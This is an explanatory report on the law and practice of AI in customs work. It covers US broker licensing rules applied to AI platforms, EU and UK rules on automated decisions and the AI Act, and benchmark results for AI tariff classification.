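Sanctions law provides a well-documented example of a user paying for a software failure. American companies may not deal with people and firms on the US Treasury's sanctions list, and many use software to check their customers and suppliers against it. In November 2019, Apple agreed to pay $466,912 to settle 47 apparent violations involving SIS, a Slovenian app developer that the Treasury had put on the list in 2015.

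Apple's screening tool had missed the company because it did not match the upper-case "SIS DOO" in Apple's records with the lower-case "SIS d.o.o." on the list. Apple also missed the company's owner, who was on the list himself and appeared in Apple's records as an account administrator, because it screened developers but not everyone connected to their accounts. Apple went on hosting and selling the apps, and collected about $1.15 million from customers who downloaded them.

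The Treasury settled with Apple, the tool's user, and did not accept the software failure as an excuse. It regarded several failures in Apple's compliance programme as reckless disregard for the sanctions rules. But Apple had reported the violations itself, which cut the starting penalty to about $576,000, half the value of the transactions, and the final settlement was lower than that.

The tool was ordinary matching software. Sanctions law is stricter than customs law because the Treasury can impose a civil penalty without proving negligence. If the clothing firm's agent misreads an invoice, the firm can at least try to prove that it took reasonable care.

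## Which customs tasks may unlicensed software perform in the United States?

Anyone who does customs business on another's behalf in the United States needs a broker's licence, and "customs business" covers much more than filing. An unlicensed vendor whose software prepares the jackets' entry can therefore break the law even if every figure is right. In January 2026, CBP applied this rule to an online platform with an AI classification tool in ruling HQ H350722.

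Software cannot hold a customs broker's licence, but an AI company can, because eCFR's *Part 111—Customs Brokers* (2026) limits licences to individuals, partnerships, associations and corporations. An individual must be a US citizen aged at least 21, be of good character and score at least 75% in CBP's examination. A corporation needs at least one officer who is a licensed broker. Anyone who intentionally does customs business for others without a licence is liable to a penalty for each transaction.

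### Preparing part of a document

Customs business covers dealings with CBP over the entry of goods, their classification and value, and the payment or refund of duty. It also covers preparing documents "in any format", or parts of them, for filing with CBP, "whether or not signed or filed by the preparer". That last phrase was already law in March 2000, when an earlier version of the broker rules appeared in the Federal Register, so Congress wrote it before today's AI existed.

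CBP ruled in *Use of an Unlicensed Data Entry Company* (2023) that identifying entry data and typing it into a broker's filing software is customs business, because it amounts to preparing part of an entry. Heizwerthy, a licensed broker, wanted an unlicensed foreign company to do this work from invoices and bills of lading. CBP ruled that the company would be doing customs business even though its workers would follow Heizwerthy's instructions and could not send anything to CBP, and Heizwerthy would audit, correct and file the data.

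By the same reasoning, software that copies "1,000 jackets" and "$50,000" from an invoice into the right boxes on a form has prepared part of an entry, even if a broker checks the boxes afterwards or nobody files the form.

The definition excludes the "mere electronic transmission" of data received for submission to CBP. CBP's *Modernization of the Customs Broker Regulations* (2022) explains that service bureaus, which provide communications and data processing for brokers and importers, work without a broker's licence. An unlicensed company may therefore send a finished entry to CBP but may not decide what goes into it. This is almost the reverse of the distinction between assistive and agentic AI, since a vendor may need a licence for a tool that only drafts but not for a program that sends the finished file.

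### Introducing importers to brokers

The platform in HQ H350722 belonged to a foreign company, which CBP did not name. The company had neither a broker's licence nor the national permit that brokers also need. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, importers paid the company for several services. They uploaded their shipping documents to the platform, which connected them with independent brokers who made the entries.

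CBP allowed the introductions because the company neither took part in deciding what information a broker must receive for entry nor sent the documents and data to CBP (CBP, quoted in Diaz and Pirson, *Even AI Needs a License*, 2026).

CBP objected to some features the company had built around the introductions, including a requirement that importers use the platform to sign powers of attorney, which authorise a broker to act for them. Finn (2026) reports in *CBP Ruling Clarifies Customs Business, Addresses AI* that CBP requires importers and brokers to execute these documents directly with each other. A summary in MLex's *US says online platform using AI improperly did customs business* (2026) gives a looser condition, that the platform must not use the power of attorney to act on someone's behalf. A later CBP notice (2026) supports Finn's stricter version, since it tells brokers to execute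 the document directly with the importer and not through a freight forwarder or other third party.

Brokers must keep clients' records confidential, so the platform's chat function was a problem for them because an unlicensed company might read their messages. Importers, however, were free to share their own data. CBP also warned that the company's fee might break the rules if it depended on the entry the broker filed, as a charge of $5 per entry would. A flat monthly subscription would avoid that link.

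### Reading documents and registering importers

The platform's optical character recognition (OCR) tool turned scanned documents into data, identified the data needed for entry and could fill it in on an entry document. CBP ruled that this was customs business. In a passage that Diaz and Pirson quote, CBP said an unlicensed entity can't decide what data should appear on an entry, "whether data is extracted manually or automatically". Using another unlicensed firm's OCR tool would not have avoided the problem. The company could pass the whole invoice for the jackets to a broker but could not pick out the price and put it on the form.

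The company also completed and submitted CBP Form 5106, which registers an importer or updates its details. CBP ruled that only a licensed broker may do this for someone else, because the form supports making entry. Finn reports that CBP had never said so explicitly before. The form requires names, addresses, contact details and a tax or similar number, so a task can be customs business even if it involves no judgement about tariffs.

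The later notice made mistakes on this form more serious. From mid-September 2026, CBP voids the number of any importer whose form it finds inaccurate or incomplete, and the importer can't enter goods until it has a valid number again. The email address must belong to the importer, so if software filled in its vendor's support address instead, the clothing firm's next shipment of jackets could be held at the port.

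The platform would have been unlawful even with a licence, because the company was abroad and customs business must take place within US customs territory (the states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico).

### Six digits and ten digits

Importers could also enter a product's name, material and use into an AI tool, which suggested tariff codes. CBP allowed suggestions of up to six digits. It did not allow eight- or ten-digit codes for customers who had engaged a broker through the platform, because the tool would then be directing customers and brokers on how to prepare the entry.

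CBP held in 2010 that classifying goods to six digits, which is not enough to complete a US entry, is not customs business. It says the same of four digits. Classifying to more digits generally requires a licence. In its 2022 rule, CBP quoted an earlier ruling under which even a "possibility" that the code will end up on an entry is enough to require one.

Reference material is an exception. CBP has let an unlicensed company build a classification database for brokers to consult, provided that clients receive a disclaimer that a licensed broker must determine the code for each entry and that the broker's opinion takes priority. The database may be used only as a resource, not to direct anyone in preparing a particular entry.

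Lawyers and forwarders disagree about how much a disclaimer helps under the 2026 ruling. Finn says an AI tool may be permissible if it gives only general guidance, operates separately from broker services and carries a meaningful disclaimer. Green Worldwide's *CBP Defines Limits of Unlicensed Digital Platforms in Ruling HQ H350722* (2026) says disclaimers make no difference when a tool gives ten-digit codes for goods that someone is importing or intends to import. Both can be right if a disclaimer is necessary but not sufficient, as in the database ruling.

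For the clothing firm, the answer would depend on the question it asked:

- If it asks for the six-digit code for a cotton jacket, an unlicensed tool may answer.
- If a designer asks for ten-digit codes to compare two fabrics, with no shipment planned, a tool with a disclaimer and no connection to a broker has a fair argument that it gives only general guidance.
- If the firm asks for the ten-digit code for 1,000 jackets that the platform's broker will enter next week, the tool may not answer.

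A lawful six-digit suggestion can still be an expensive mistake. The international nomenclature separates many garments by fibre within those six digits, so the software could put the jackets under the wrong material.

### Does the ruling limit AI or unlicensed firms?

Diaz and Pirson read the ruling as a limit on AI. They say it will leave AI agents now in development "far more limited" than their designers planned, and that AI can't replace US brokers in administrative or analytical work. Green Worldwide, a freight forwarder, reads it as a limit on unlicensed firms and says technology does not change the rules on customs business.

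The second reading explains CBP's decisions better. In the Heizwerthy case people did the typing, and CBP reached the same result as it had in 2009 for a contractor's OCR software. *Customs Business Confusion* (2022), by the lawyer Robert Shapiro, describes another case, in which CBP found that a supplier could not lawfully tell customers the tariff codes for its own merchandise. CBP reasoned that advice on a code is a necessary part of preparing the documents, and this would apply equally to advice from a person with a printed tariff. A notice on Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Section 301 Tariffs* (2026) page also calls the 2026 ruling consistent with earlier decisions.

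Diaz and Pirson are right about the commercial effect, though. An agent that reads an invoice, picks a ten-digit code and completes the entry does customs business at each step. An unlicensed company can't sell that service to importers. It can either get a licence and work within the United States or try to sell the software to people who may lawfully do the work themselves.

CBP may also reach a different conclusion about other platforms. A CBP ruling letter assumes that the facts in the request are accurate and complete, and it does not bind CBP if the actual facts differ. A company whose platform has a different design can request its own ruling.

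### The same software in a broker's office

A licensed broker may do everything that CBP forbade the platform to do. If the broker's own staff run OCR and classification software on the broker's own systems, the broker is preparing the entry with the software as a tool.

The law is less clear when a vendor runs the software for the broker. In the 2009 case, a licensed broker would have transmitted the entry, but CBP still held that the OCR provider would be doing customs business because it would determine which data went to CBP. A broker may not let an unlicensed third party do customs business on its behalf. The legality of the arrangement could therefore depend largely on whether the broker or the vendor sets the rules for extracting data and choosing codes.

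Only brokers, importers and approved service bureaus may use the interface through which filers send entries to CBP. In the Heizwerthy case, CBP objected to giving an outside company access through the broker's account. A broker needs each client's written permission before showing that client's records to a vendor. The broker must keep the original electronic records on a server in the United States, although backups can be abroad.

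The regulation requires customs business to take place in US customs territory but does not mention computing, and the rules on records do not settle where an AI model may run. If a US broker uses a model hosted in Ireland to choose ten-digit codes, CBP could argue that part of the customs business takes place in Ireland. The broker could answer that its staff in the United States do the business and only the computing happens elsewhere.

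### Importers working on their own goods

Importers acting solely on their own account do not need a licence, and neither do their authorised regular employees and officers who act only for them. The clothing firm can therefore build an agent and let it file all 200 jacket entries, though it risks penalties for careless filing if the entries are wrong.

This exemption covers the importer and its staff, but not an outside company that prepares entries for it. Hosted software falls between a tool and a service, and the two law firms describe the ruling differently on this point. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the objection to longer codes concerns customers who have engaged a broker through the platform, which would mean that an importer might be able to get ten-digit codes from a vendor and file the entry itself. Finn describes a broader rule, under which a tool performs a licensed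 function if it provides such codes for goods intended for import. An importer relying on hosted software would be safer asking CBP than choosing between the two summaries.

The rules are looser for corporate groups. A company without a licence may help a related business use reasonable care if one owns more than half of the other or the same company owns more than half of both. According to Shapiro, CBP lets the helping company gather and organise information and record it in background papers, but not prepare or file customs documents. The clothing firm's parent could offer its subsidiaries an AI tool that suggests codes, but the parent would need a licence if the tool also completed their entries, even if a subsidiary's clerk filed them.

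### Supervising an AI agent under rules for employees

Licensed brokers must exercise "responsible supervision and control" over their customs business. The eCFR defines this as the supervision needed to ensure that the business is done properly, including that employees provide substantially the same quality of service the broker must provide. Brokerage firms must also employ enough licensed brokers.

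These rules define an employee as a person who meets the common law definition and is in a broker's service, so an AI agent is not an employee. The rule that lets a broker's unlicensed employees do customs business therefore does not cover AI agents, and neither does the rule that makes the broker strictly responsible for what employees do within the scope of their employment. But the general duty covers all of the broker's customs business, including any part done with software.

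CBP may consider 13 listed factors when it judges supervision, and it can add others. Some suit an agent much better than others.

| What CBP may consider | How well it fits an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Training and instructions given to employees | Partly: tests and written limits do a similar job, but the rule mentions only employees |
| Access to current regulations and tariff schedules | Well: an agent using an old tariff will choose old codes |
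| Volume and type of business | Well: one agent may handle the work of many clerks |
| Share of transactions rejected | Poorly: CBP's system can accept a wrong code that is valid in itself |
| Frequency of audits and reviews by a licensed broker | Well: a broker can check entries whoever or whatever prepared them |
| Visits to offices that have no licensed broker | Hardly at all, unless staff there run the agent |

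The reject rate could be misleading, because an agent that put the 4% code on all 200 jacket entries might have no rejections and so appear to be very well supervised.

It is harder to judge how many licensed brokers a firm needs. During the 2022 rulemaking, one commenter suggested requiring an additional licensed broker once an office had more than 15 employees doing customs business. CBP refused to set any ratio, because the right number depends on the firm's size, its employees' skills and the complexity of their tasks. If a brokerage replaced 30 clerks with an AI agent and still filed 1,500 entries a day, a ratio based on employees would require fewer licensed brokers. Without such a ratio, CBP can consider the number of entries and ask who is checking them.

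Reviewing each day's 1,500 entries at two minutes each would take 50 hours, so no one person could check them all. CBP has said that sampling is generally adequate for supervision, but that whether a particular method is enough depends on the circumstances. CBP was answering a question about codes chosen by employees, and it gave no sample size. Sampling may also not satisfy a broker's separate duty to ascertain that the information it gives a client is correct.

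As written, the general duty can therefore apply to an AI agent, but brokers have little guidance on how to meet it. Mistakes are also about to become more expensive. Newsroom America reports that CBP is revising its guidelines so that it can pursue brokers under section 1592 as well as under the licensing law, which has capped penalties at $30,000.

### Requests for guidance and other countries' rules

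The National Customs Brokers & Forwarders Association of America published a white paper on AI in May 2026. According to International Trade Today's *NCBFAA Says AI a 'Natural Evolution,' Brokers Should Maintain Central Role* (2026), the association wants the definition of customs business to depend on who directs and supervises the preparation of an entry, whatever tools they use. It asked CBP to confirm that brokers may use third-party automation, and that using technology to digitise documents is not customs business when a broker supervises and controls the technology.

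That confirmation would remove much of the doubt the 2009 ruling creates for brokers who use a vendor's OCR. The association's members would also benefit from a test that keeps licensed brokers central to the work. CBP does not appear to have replied, and its August notice on Form 5106 does not mention AI.

Australia also licenses customs brokers, and its forwarders' and brokers' association takes a similar position. In principles issued in April 2026, the association says that AI should support professional judgement and that licensed brokers must remain accountable for regulatory decisions (IFCBAA, 2026).

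The United Kingdom, by contrast, has traditionally let firms act as customs agents without a licence. With the client's authorisation, a company there could read an invoice, choose the full tariff code and lodge the declaration without passing a state examination, so the platform's OCR tool would not have needed a licensed operator. The client would still need to know whether the company was acting as a direct or an indirect representative, because an indirect representative can also owe the duty.

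## When does the law treat a recommendation as an automated decision?

Customs authorities use AI too, mainly to choose which goods to check. US-PECC cites a July 2024 World Customs Organization survey in which 12 of 116 administrations had fully adopted AI or machine learning and 88 were developing or considering it. These systems mostly produce scores and flags, which an officer may or may not read before something happens to the goods. If the law treats such an output as a decision, the person affected may be entitled to an explanation, a human review or an appeal.

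### Scores, inspections and releases

Suppose an authority's system gives the 1,000 jackets a risk score of 87 out of 100 because their price looks low. The score alone has no legal effect on the importer. The jackets can still leave the port, and the duty does not change.

If the authority orders an inspection, the jackets are delayed. In the EU, the declarant must also pay to have the goods moved to the place of examination and handled there. The order does not establish that anything is wrong, but a two-week delay can be expensive for a firm that sells winter clothes.

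An automatic release has more legal effect than either, because it lets the importer take the goods without an officer having read the declaration. An authority that receives 10,000 declarations a day might release 9,700 this way and send 300 to officers. Nearly all its fully automated decisions would then favour the importer, and most disputes would come from the 300 sent to officers.

The Union Customs Code defines a decision as an act by which a customs authority rules on a particular case, with legal effects on the persons concerned. A refusal to release the jackets and a demand for more duty both meet this definition. The score does not, because it does not rule on the case. An inspection order is harder to classify, since it imposes costs but settles nothing about the goods. EU data protection law has a broader concept of a decision, which can include a score.

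### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The right covers decisions based on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate, for example, a person's reliability, behaviour or economic situation.

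In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained how Article 22 applies to scores. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and a broad outline of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

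The CJEU held that calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. It applied three conditions:

- There must be a decision. The CJEU read this word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation about someone's creditworthiness.
- The decision must be based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, by profiling.
- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

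A score therefore counts as a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have to explain it, and the bank generally could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Article 22 prohibits such decisions even if the person never objects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Whichever exception applies, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their side and challenge the decision.

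Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU's ruling rested on a factual finding about how banks behaved. The court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A risk score would look decisive if customs officers held 99 of every 100 consignments that scored above 80, but the answer would be much less clear if they held 60.

In SCHUFA, one organisation calculated the score and another used it. A customs authority that calculates its own scores has the information needed to explain them, so a court could simply ask whether an officer made the decision. The authority would lack that information if it bought its scores from a vendor that kept the method secret.

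### Most importers are companies

The GDPR protects natural persons (human beings), but most importers are companies. If the clothing firm were a French company, it could not use Article 22 to challenge a customs score, no matter how closely officers followed the score. A self-employed tailor who imported jackets in her own name might be able to do so.

The tailor would first have to show that the system processed data about her, not just her jackets. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes a customs system that assesses goods from the container number, description, route, transport and payment method. The Commission does not regard this as profiling, because the system evaluates consignments. The example concerns the EU's AI Act, but that law uses the GDPR's definition of profiling. A score that took account of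 the tailor's past customs violations would come closer to profiling, because it would partly assess her reliability.

She would also have to show that the effect on her was significant. A refusal to release her whole winter stock resembles a refused loan much more than a one-day inspection does.

Even then, the authority might argue that the law authorises the decision. According to the GDPR's recitals, which explain its purpose, a law may authorise monitoring for fraud and tax evasion. The Union Customs Code requires authorities to base their checks, apart from random ones, mainly on electronic risk analysis. It is unclear whether that is enough to authorise a decision without any human involvement, because the authorising law must also protect the person's rights.

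Article 22 of the GDPR is largely irrelevant to the trader's own classification software. A tariff code describes goods, such as jackets, not people, so a suggested code is not an automated decision under the GDPR even if a clerk accepts every suggestion.

### Customs authorities under the AI Act

The AI Act covers systems that affect companies as well as people, but it imposes its strictest duties only on "high-risk" systems. These are legal but must meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. According to the European Commission, a system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs a third-party safety assessment under certain EU laws, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act.

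Annex III is an exhaustive list of eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The one that sounds most like customs is "migration, asylum and border control management". Its four uses, which include lie detectors and the examination of visa applications, all concern people rather than cargo.

Law enforcement is the high-risk area closest to customs work, but under Recital 59 of the AI Act, systems specifically intended for customs authorities' administrative proceedings should not be classified as high-risk law enforcement systems. The European Commission applies this exclusion to import, export and transit procedures, and gives the example of a system that helps officers judge whether goods are likely to break the rules.

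The law treats criminal investigations differently. Profiling people during one is a listed high-risk use, so a system that profiles suspected smugglers would be high-risk. A system that looks for odd shipping routes to find trafficked goods would not be, because it does not assess people. One customs authority could run both kinds of system, and the second kind would become high-risk if its provider also intended it for a listed use.

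The system that scored the jackets 87 is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, even if it orders every inspection without an officer. The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, and in the Commission's view human involvement can't change that purpose. The outcome in the SCHUFA case, by contrast, depended on how banks actually used the score.

### Recommendations are not preparation

Under Article 6(3) of the Act, a system with a use listed in Annex III can avoid high-risk status if it performs one of four kinds of limited task. The table applies the Commission's draft guidelines to a hypothetical tool that helps customs investigators evaluate evidence in a smuggling case, which is a listed use.

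| Exempt task | What the tool may do | What would end the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Turn scanned invoices into text and sort them into fixed folders | Ranking the invoices by how useful they are |
| Improving finished human work | Point out contradictions in an investigator's completed report | Putting a substantially different conclusion in its place |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Show where a completed assessment departs from earlier ones | Proposing the outcome of a live case |
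| A preparatory task | Find the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a result in this case |

The last row matters most for assistive AI. According to the European Commission, a tool designed to give a specific recommendation or evaluation plays a decisive role in the case, even if an official makes the final decision. General information, such as a list of relevant laws, can count as preparatory. The CJEU also refused to treat SCHUFA's score as merely preparatory, so the two laws lead to similar results on this point.

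A system that profiles people cannot use any of the exemptions. A provider also cannot avoid the rules by splitting an agent into harmless-looking parts. If one module reads documents, another searches records and a third suggests a suspect, the Commission would assess them as one system, and the document reader would lose its exemption.

Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. They must document their reasons before selling the system or putting it into service, and register it in an EU database.

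### Is private trade software high-risk?

The software that importers and brokers use for ordinary tariff classification and filing is almost certainly not high-risk, although some commentary treats it as such. Annex III does not mention customs declarations, and a program that chooses a code for jackets is not a safety component of a product. The exemption in Article 6(3) is irrelevant here because it applies only to systems listed in Annex III.

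The European Commission says that a private firm does not act on a public authority's behalf when it meets its own legal obligations. Its example is an accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering because the law requires it to. An importer declaring its own goods is in much the same position, and a broker acts for its client. This weighs against the argument that a broker's software does part of the customs authority's job because the authority relies on the declaration.

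This also applies to agentic AI. An agent that files entries unsupervised may be much riskier for the importer than a tool that only suggests codes, but neither has a listed purpose.

Richer's *Agentic AI in global trade compliance* argues that agents for customs classification and sanctions screening create significant risks, particularly under the AI Act. The abstract does not call these agents high-risk, but it recommends human oversight and continuous post-market monitoring, which the Act requires for high-risk systems. Richer also argues more broadly that agents are opaque, work at scale and make their own decisions, so their errors are harder to explain and correct. The 200 jacket entries show why this justifies monitoring, but the importer's legal exposure for them comes mainly from customs law and would be the same without the AI Act.

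An added feature can still make a trade product high-risk. A broker's software could fall under the Act's employment rules if it also monitored and evaluated the performance of individual clerks. Software that assessed the creditworthiness of self-employed customers could also be high-risk. Other duties, such as telling people when they are dealing with a chatbot, apply whatever the classification.

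The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules since Richer gave August 2026 as the date when the Act becomes fully applicable. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a set of changes called the Digital Omnibus, applies these rules from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products and safety components. A system already in use by the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. But providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

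The Commission's reading could also change. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the Commission's guidelines are not binding and that only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the software vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The exclusion for administrative customs work is more secure than most of the examples because it comes from a recital in the Act.

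### Computers that decide in an official's name

Australia deals with the question more directly. Section 126H of its Customs Act 1901 lets the head of customs arrange for computer programs to make any decision that a customs officer may or must make under customs law. The law treats the program's decision as the officer's own. If a program refuses a request from the clothing firm, the firm can challenge the refusal as if an officer had made it. The government can't argue that there was no decision because no person was involved.

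The 2018 Australian tax case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* shows why such a rule is useful. A tax officer entered details into a template, and a computer produced a letter that appeared to release a taxpayer from interest if he paid a lump sum. He paid, but the tax office later demanded the interest. Most of the judges held that the office had never decided to waive it, because no officer had gone through the mental process of reaching that conclusion. Justice Kerr dissented, saying that complex decisions made without human mental processes were "rapidly becoming unexceptional" (quoted in Huggins, 2021).

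Section 126H does not turn every output into a decision, though. If the program only ranks consignments and an officer chooses which to hold, the officer's choice is the decision. The section determines whose decision it was, whereas the SCHUFA judgment addresses whether the decision had in effect already been made when the score was produced.

In the United Kingdom, a decision is based solely on automated processing under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The UK now allows most such decisions if the person affected is told about them and can comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply when the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records. Like the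 GDPR, these rules protect individuals, not companies.

The UK test and the SCHUFA test will often lead to the same result. An officer who confirms 300 holds in an hour has 12 seconds for each, which is unlikely to be meaningful involvement under the UK test, and the score is probably decisive under SCHUFA. The results could differ for an officer who spends 20 minutes on every file and still agrees with the score 99% of the time. In the UK, that would probably count as a human decision. In the EU, someone could argue that the officer draws strongly on the score, although the CJEU was not asked about a bank that carefully examined every application.

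### The right to know and the right to appeal

An importer can't apply any of these tests without knowing what the software did. US-PECC recommends that customs authorities tell traders when they use AI, whether its output is advisory or decisive, what information the trader must provide and how to contest an error. It also recommends disclosing the system's legal authority and purpose, the type of data it uses, the role of human review and the kinds of evidence an affected trader may request. Under its proposal, authorities could keep their security rules, model weights and operational thresholds secret, since a smuggler who knew what score triggered an inspection could try to stay below it.

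These are recommendations and give the clothing firm no enforceable right. The US Department of Homeland Security publishes a list of CBP's AI uses, which includes cargo screening and risk models of trading firms. But an importer can't tell from the list whether one of these tools delayed its jackets.

Agencies also need to use the label "advisory" consistently. US-PECC warns that one agency might use an anomaly score only to choose goods for screening while another treats a similar score as presumptive evidence of a violation. It calls for common guidance on when officers may rely on AI, how they should record that reliance and what further evidence they need before imposing a penalty. For higher-risk uses, authorities should keep enough records to explain why they selected, delayed or released a shipment.

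Customs law already gives both companies and individuals rights of appeal. In the EU, an authority must normally give its reasons and let the trader respond before it takes an adverse decision, and the trader can then appeal. In the United States, an importer can protest CBP's decisions on matters such as value, classification, duty and the exclusion of goods. If CBP has not decided whether to admit goods within 30 days of their presentation for examination, US law generally treats the delay as a decision to exclude them, which the importer can protest.

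Risk scores and inspection orders are not on the US list of decisions that an importer can protest. This may not matter if CBP then raises the duty on the jackets, because the dispute will be about what they are made of, and the importer can win without seeing the score. It matters more if CBP's system has confused a firm with another importer, and CBP keeps inspecting the firm's shipments and then releasing them. That firm has no decision it can protest, so it needs a channel for correcting the error, which US-PECC also recommends.

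## How reliable are AI systems at customs work?

In a test published in 2026, the best AI system gave the correct US tariff code for fewer than half of the products. The delivery company UPS reported that, of the packages that needed US customs clearance, it was clearing 90% without manual intervention. Both figures can be right because goods can clear customs under a wrong code.

### Full tariff codes for 632 products

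Researchers measure how accurately AI systems classify products with benchmarks, fixed sets of products with agreed answers. In *HSCODECOMP*, Lan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models and agents on 632 products from a large online marketplace. Each listing included a title, price, attributes and picture, and was often cluttered with marketing terms. The systems had to give each product's ten-digit US tariff code. Two experts coded each product separately, and a senior expert settled any disagreement.

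The best system, the open-source agent framework SmolAgents running OpenAI's GPT-5, got 46.8% of the codes right. Human experts scored 95%, and GPT-5 on its own scored 29%. The agent did better than GPT-5 alone mainly because it could look things up, and its score fell to 36.7% when the researchers took away the tariff rules.

Clothing was especially hard. Every system failed on 71% of the men's clothing, although that category contained only 14 products.

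Having the agent do more work on each product didn't help much. The researchers ran it up to 16 times per product and took the most common answer, which made almost no difference. Asking it to check its own work lowered the score slightly. Another agent, WebSailor, improved from 35.4% to 40.8% when they stopped it from reasoning at length, because long reasoning tended to drift away from the rules. If an agent picks the wrong code for the jackets, asking it again will probably produce the same code.

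In *ATLAS*, Yuvraj and Devarakonda (2025) of the company Flexify.AI built an earlier benchmark from CBP's published rulings. Their model, also called ATLAS, is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that they trained further on 18,254 rulings. On 200 other rulings, ATLAS got 40% of the ten-digit codes right and GPT-5-Thinking got 25%. There was no human score for comparison.

The products in these rulings are probably harder to classify than everyday imports, since importers tend to ask CBP about goods whose code is in doubt. But the product descriptions may make the test too easy. An AI model wrote them from the rulings, with access to the correct code, so they may mention decisive details that an ordinary invoice leaves out.

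### Why a six-digit score flatters a system

Many tests stop at the six international digits. That makes systems look better than they would on an American entry, which needs all ten.

| System and test | Six digits correct | Ten digits correct | Correct six-digit codes that were also right at ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolAgents with GPT-5, 632 products | 62.4% | 46.8% | 75% |
| GPT-5 alone, same products | 60.0% | 29.3% | 49% |
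| ATLAS, 200 rulings | 57.5% | 40.0% | 70% |
| GPT-5-Thinking, same rulings | 55.5% | 25.0% | 45% |

GPT-5 alone scores almost as well as the agent on the first six digits of a code, but about half of the codes it gets right to six digits are wrong at ten. A firm that compared only six-digit scores would see little reason to pay for the agent, even though the agent gets far more ten-digit codes right.

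The test covered only 200 rulings, so small differences in the table may not be meaningful. ATLAS beat GPT-5-Thinking by four rulings at six digits, which could easily be chance. Its lead of 30 rulings at ten digits is much more convincing.

The United States normally sets the duty rate by the first eight digits of a code and uses the last two for statistics. SmolAgents got the first eight digits right for 52.4% of the products, so for about 6% of them it would have found the right rate but declared the wrong code. It could also find the right rate by luck, when a wrong code carries the same duty as the right one. The error rate for duty is therefore lower than the error rate for codes, but none of these tests measured the duty error rate.

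### What newer models can do

Most tests of newer models have covered only the first six digits of the tariff code. In *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), whose team includes staff of a Chinese customs bureau, tested Alibaba's Qwen3.6-plus on the same 632 products. Their system uses the Chinese tariff, which shares only the first six digits with the American one.

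Despite the paper's title, the system is a workflow and not an agent under the distinction that Ali and colleagues draw, because engineers fixed the order of its six steps:

1. It extracts the material, form, function and intended use from the description.
2. It searches the tariff and retrieves about 40 possible headings.
3. It cuts these to about ten by comparing the heading texts with the product.
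4. It reads the tariff's legal notes, which can rule a heading out, and keeps three.
5. It chooses a six-digit code.
6. It presents three candidate codes, with arguments for and against each and quotations from the notes.

The first candidate was right for 64.2% of the 632 products. SmolAgents with GPT-5 reached 62.4%, and a gap that small could be due to chance. An agent that plans its own steps therefore has no clear advantage here over a fixed sequence, perhaps because the tariff already sets the order for narrowing down a code.

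The right code was among the three candidates for 78.3% of the products. That higher figure applies to an assistive tool, which can show a clerk all three, but software that files by itself has to choose one. The workflow's first choice had the wrong four-digit heading for 158 products. For 102 of them, the right heading was on its final shortlist but ranked too low. A clerk who knew the product could have corrected some of those 102 errors.

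The difficulty of classifying a product affects accuracy at least as much as the choice of model. *Constraint-Aware Hierarchical Search for Regulation-Driven Fine-Grained Classification* (Wang, Tan and Chen, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 on 370 easy products and 370 hard ones. The paper's system moves down the tariff one level at a time and compares only the branches below its current position. It got 90.4% of the easy products right at six digits, but only 58.3% of the hard ones. When simply asked for a code, the model got 36.3% of the easy products and 17.9% of the hard ones right.

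The hard products closely resemble goods with a different code. For example, two hot-rolled stainless steel plates have different codes because one is 12 mm thick and the other 6 mm. The system's accuracy on these products fell from 84.8% at the first level to 73.0% at the second and 58.3% at the third, because it can't correct an error made at an earlier level.

Even the 58.3% figure comes from a test with good paperwork, because Wang and colleagues revised or removed products whose descriptions were ambiguous or lacked a decisive detail. An invoice that omitted the jackets' fibre content would not have passed their checks, but importers do receive such invoices.

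No one seems to have published a ten-digit score for the strongest models of 2026. GPT-5's 46.8% with SmolAgents is a poor guide to what the best agent could do now, because much stronger models have come out since GPT-5's release in August 2025. The nearest evidence comes from export controls, where officials assign goods a different kind of code that helps determine whether they need an export licence. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, tried sample questions on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 for *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* (2026). The model identified an Nvidia circuit board from a picture alone and correctly combined separate parts of the regulations.

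IAPS called the results promising but preliminary. The model sometimes relied on hints in the questions, such as a figure that exactly matched a legal threshold, and there were too few questions to estimate an error rate. IAPS also held that no errors are acceptable in export classification, a much stricter standard than most customs vendors set.

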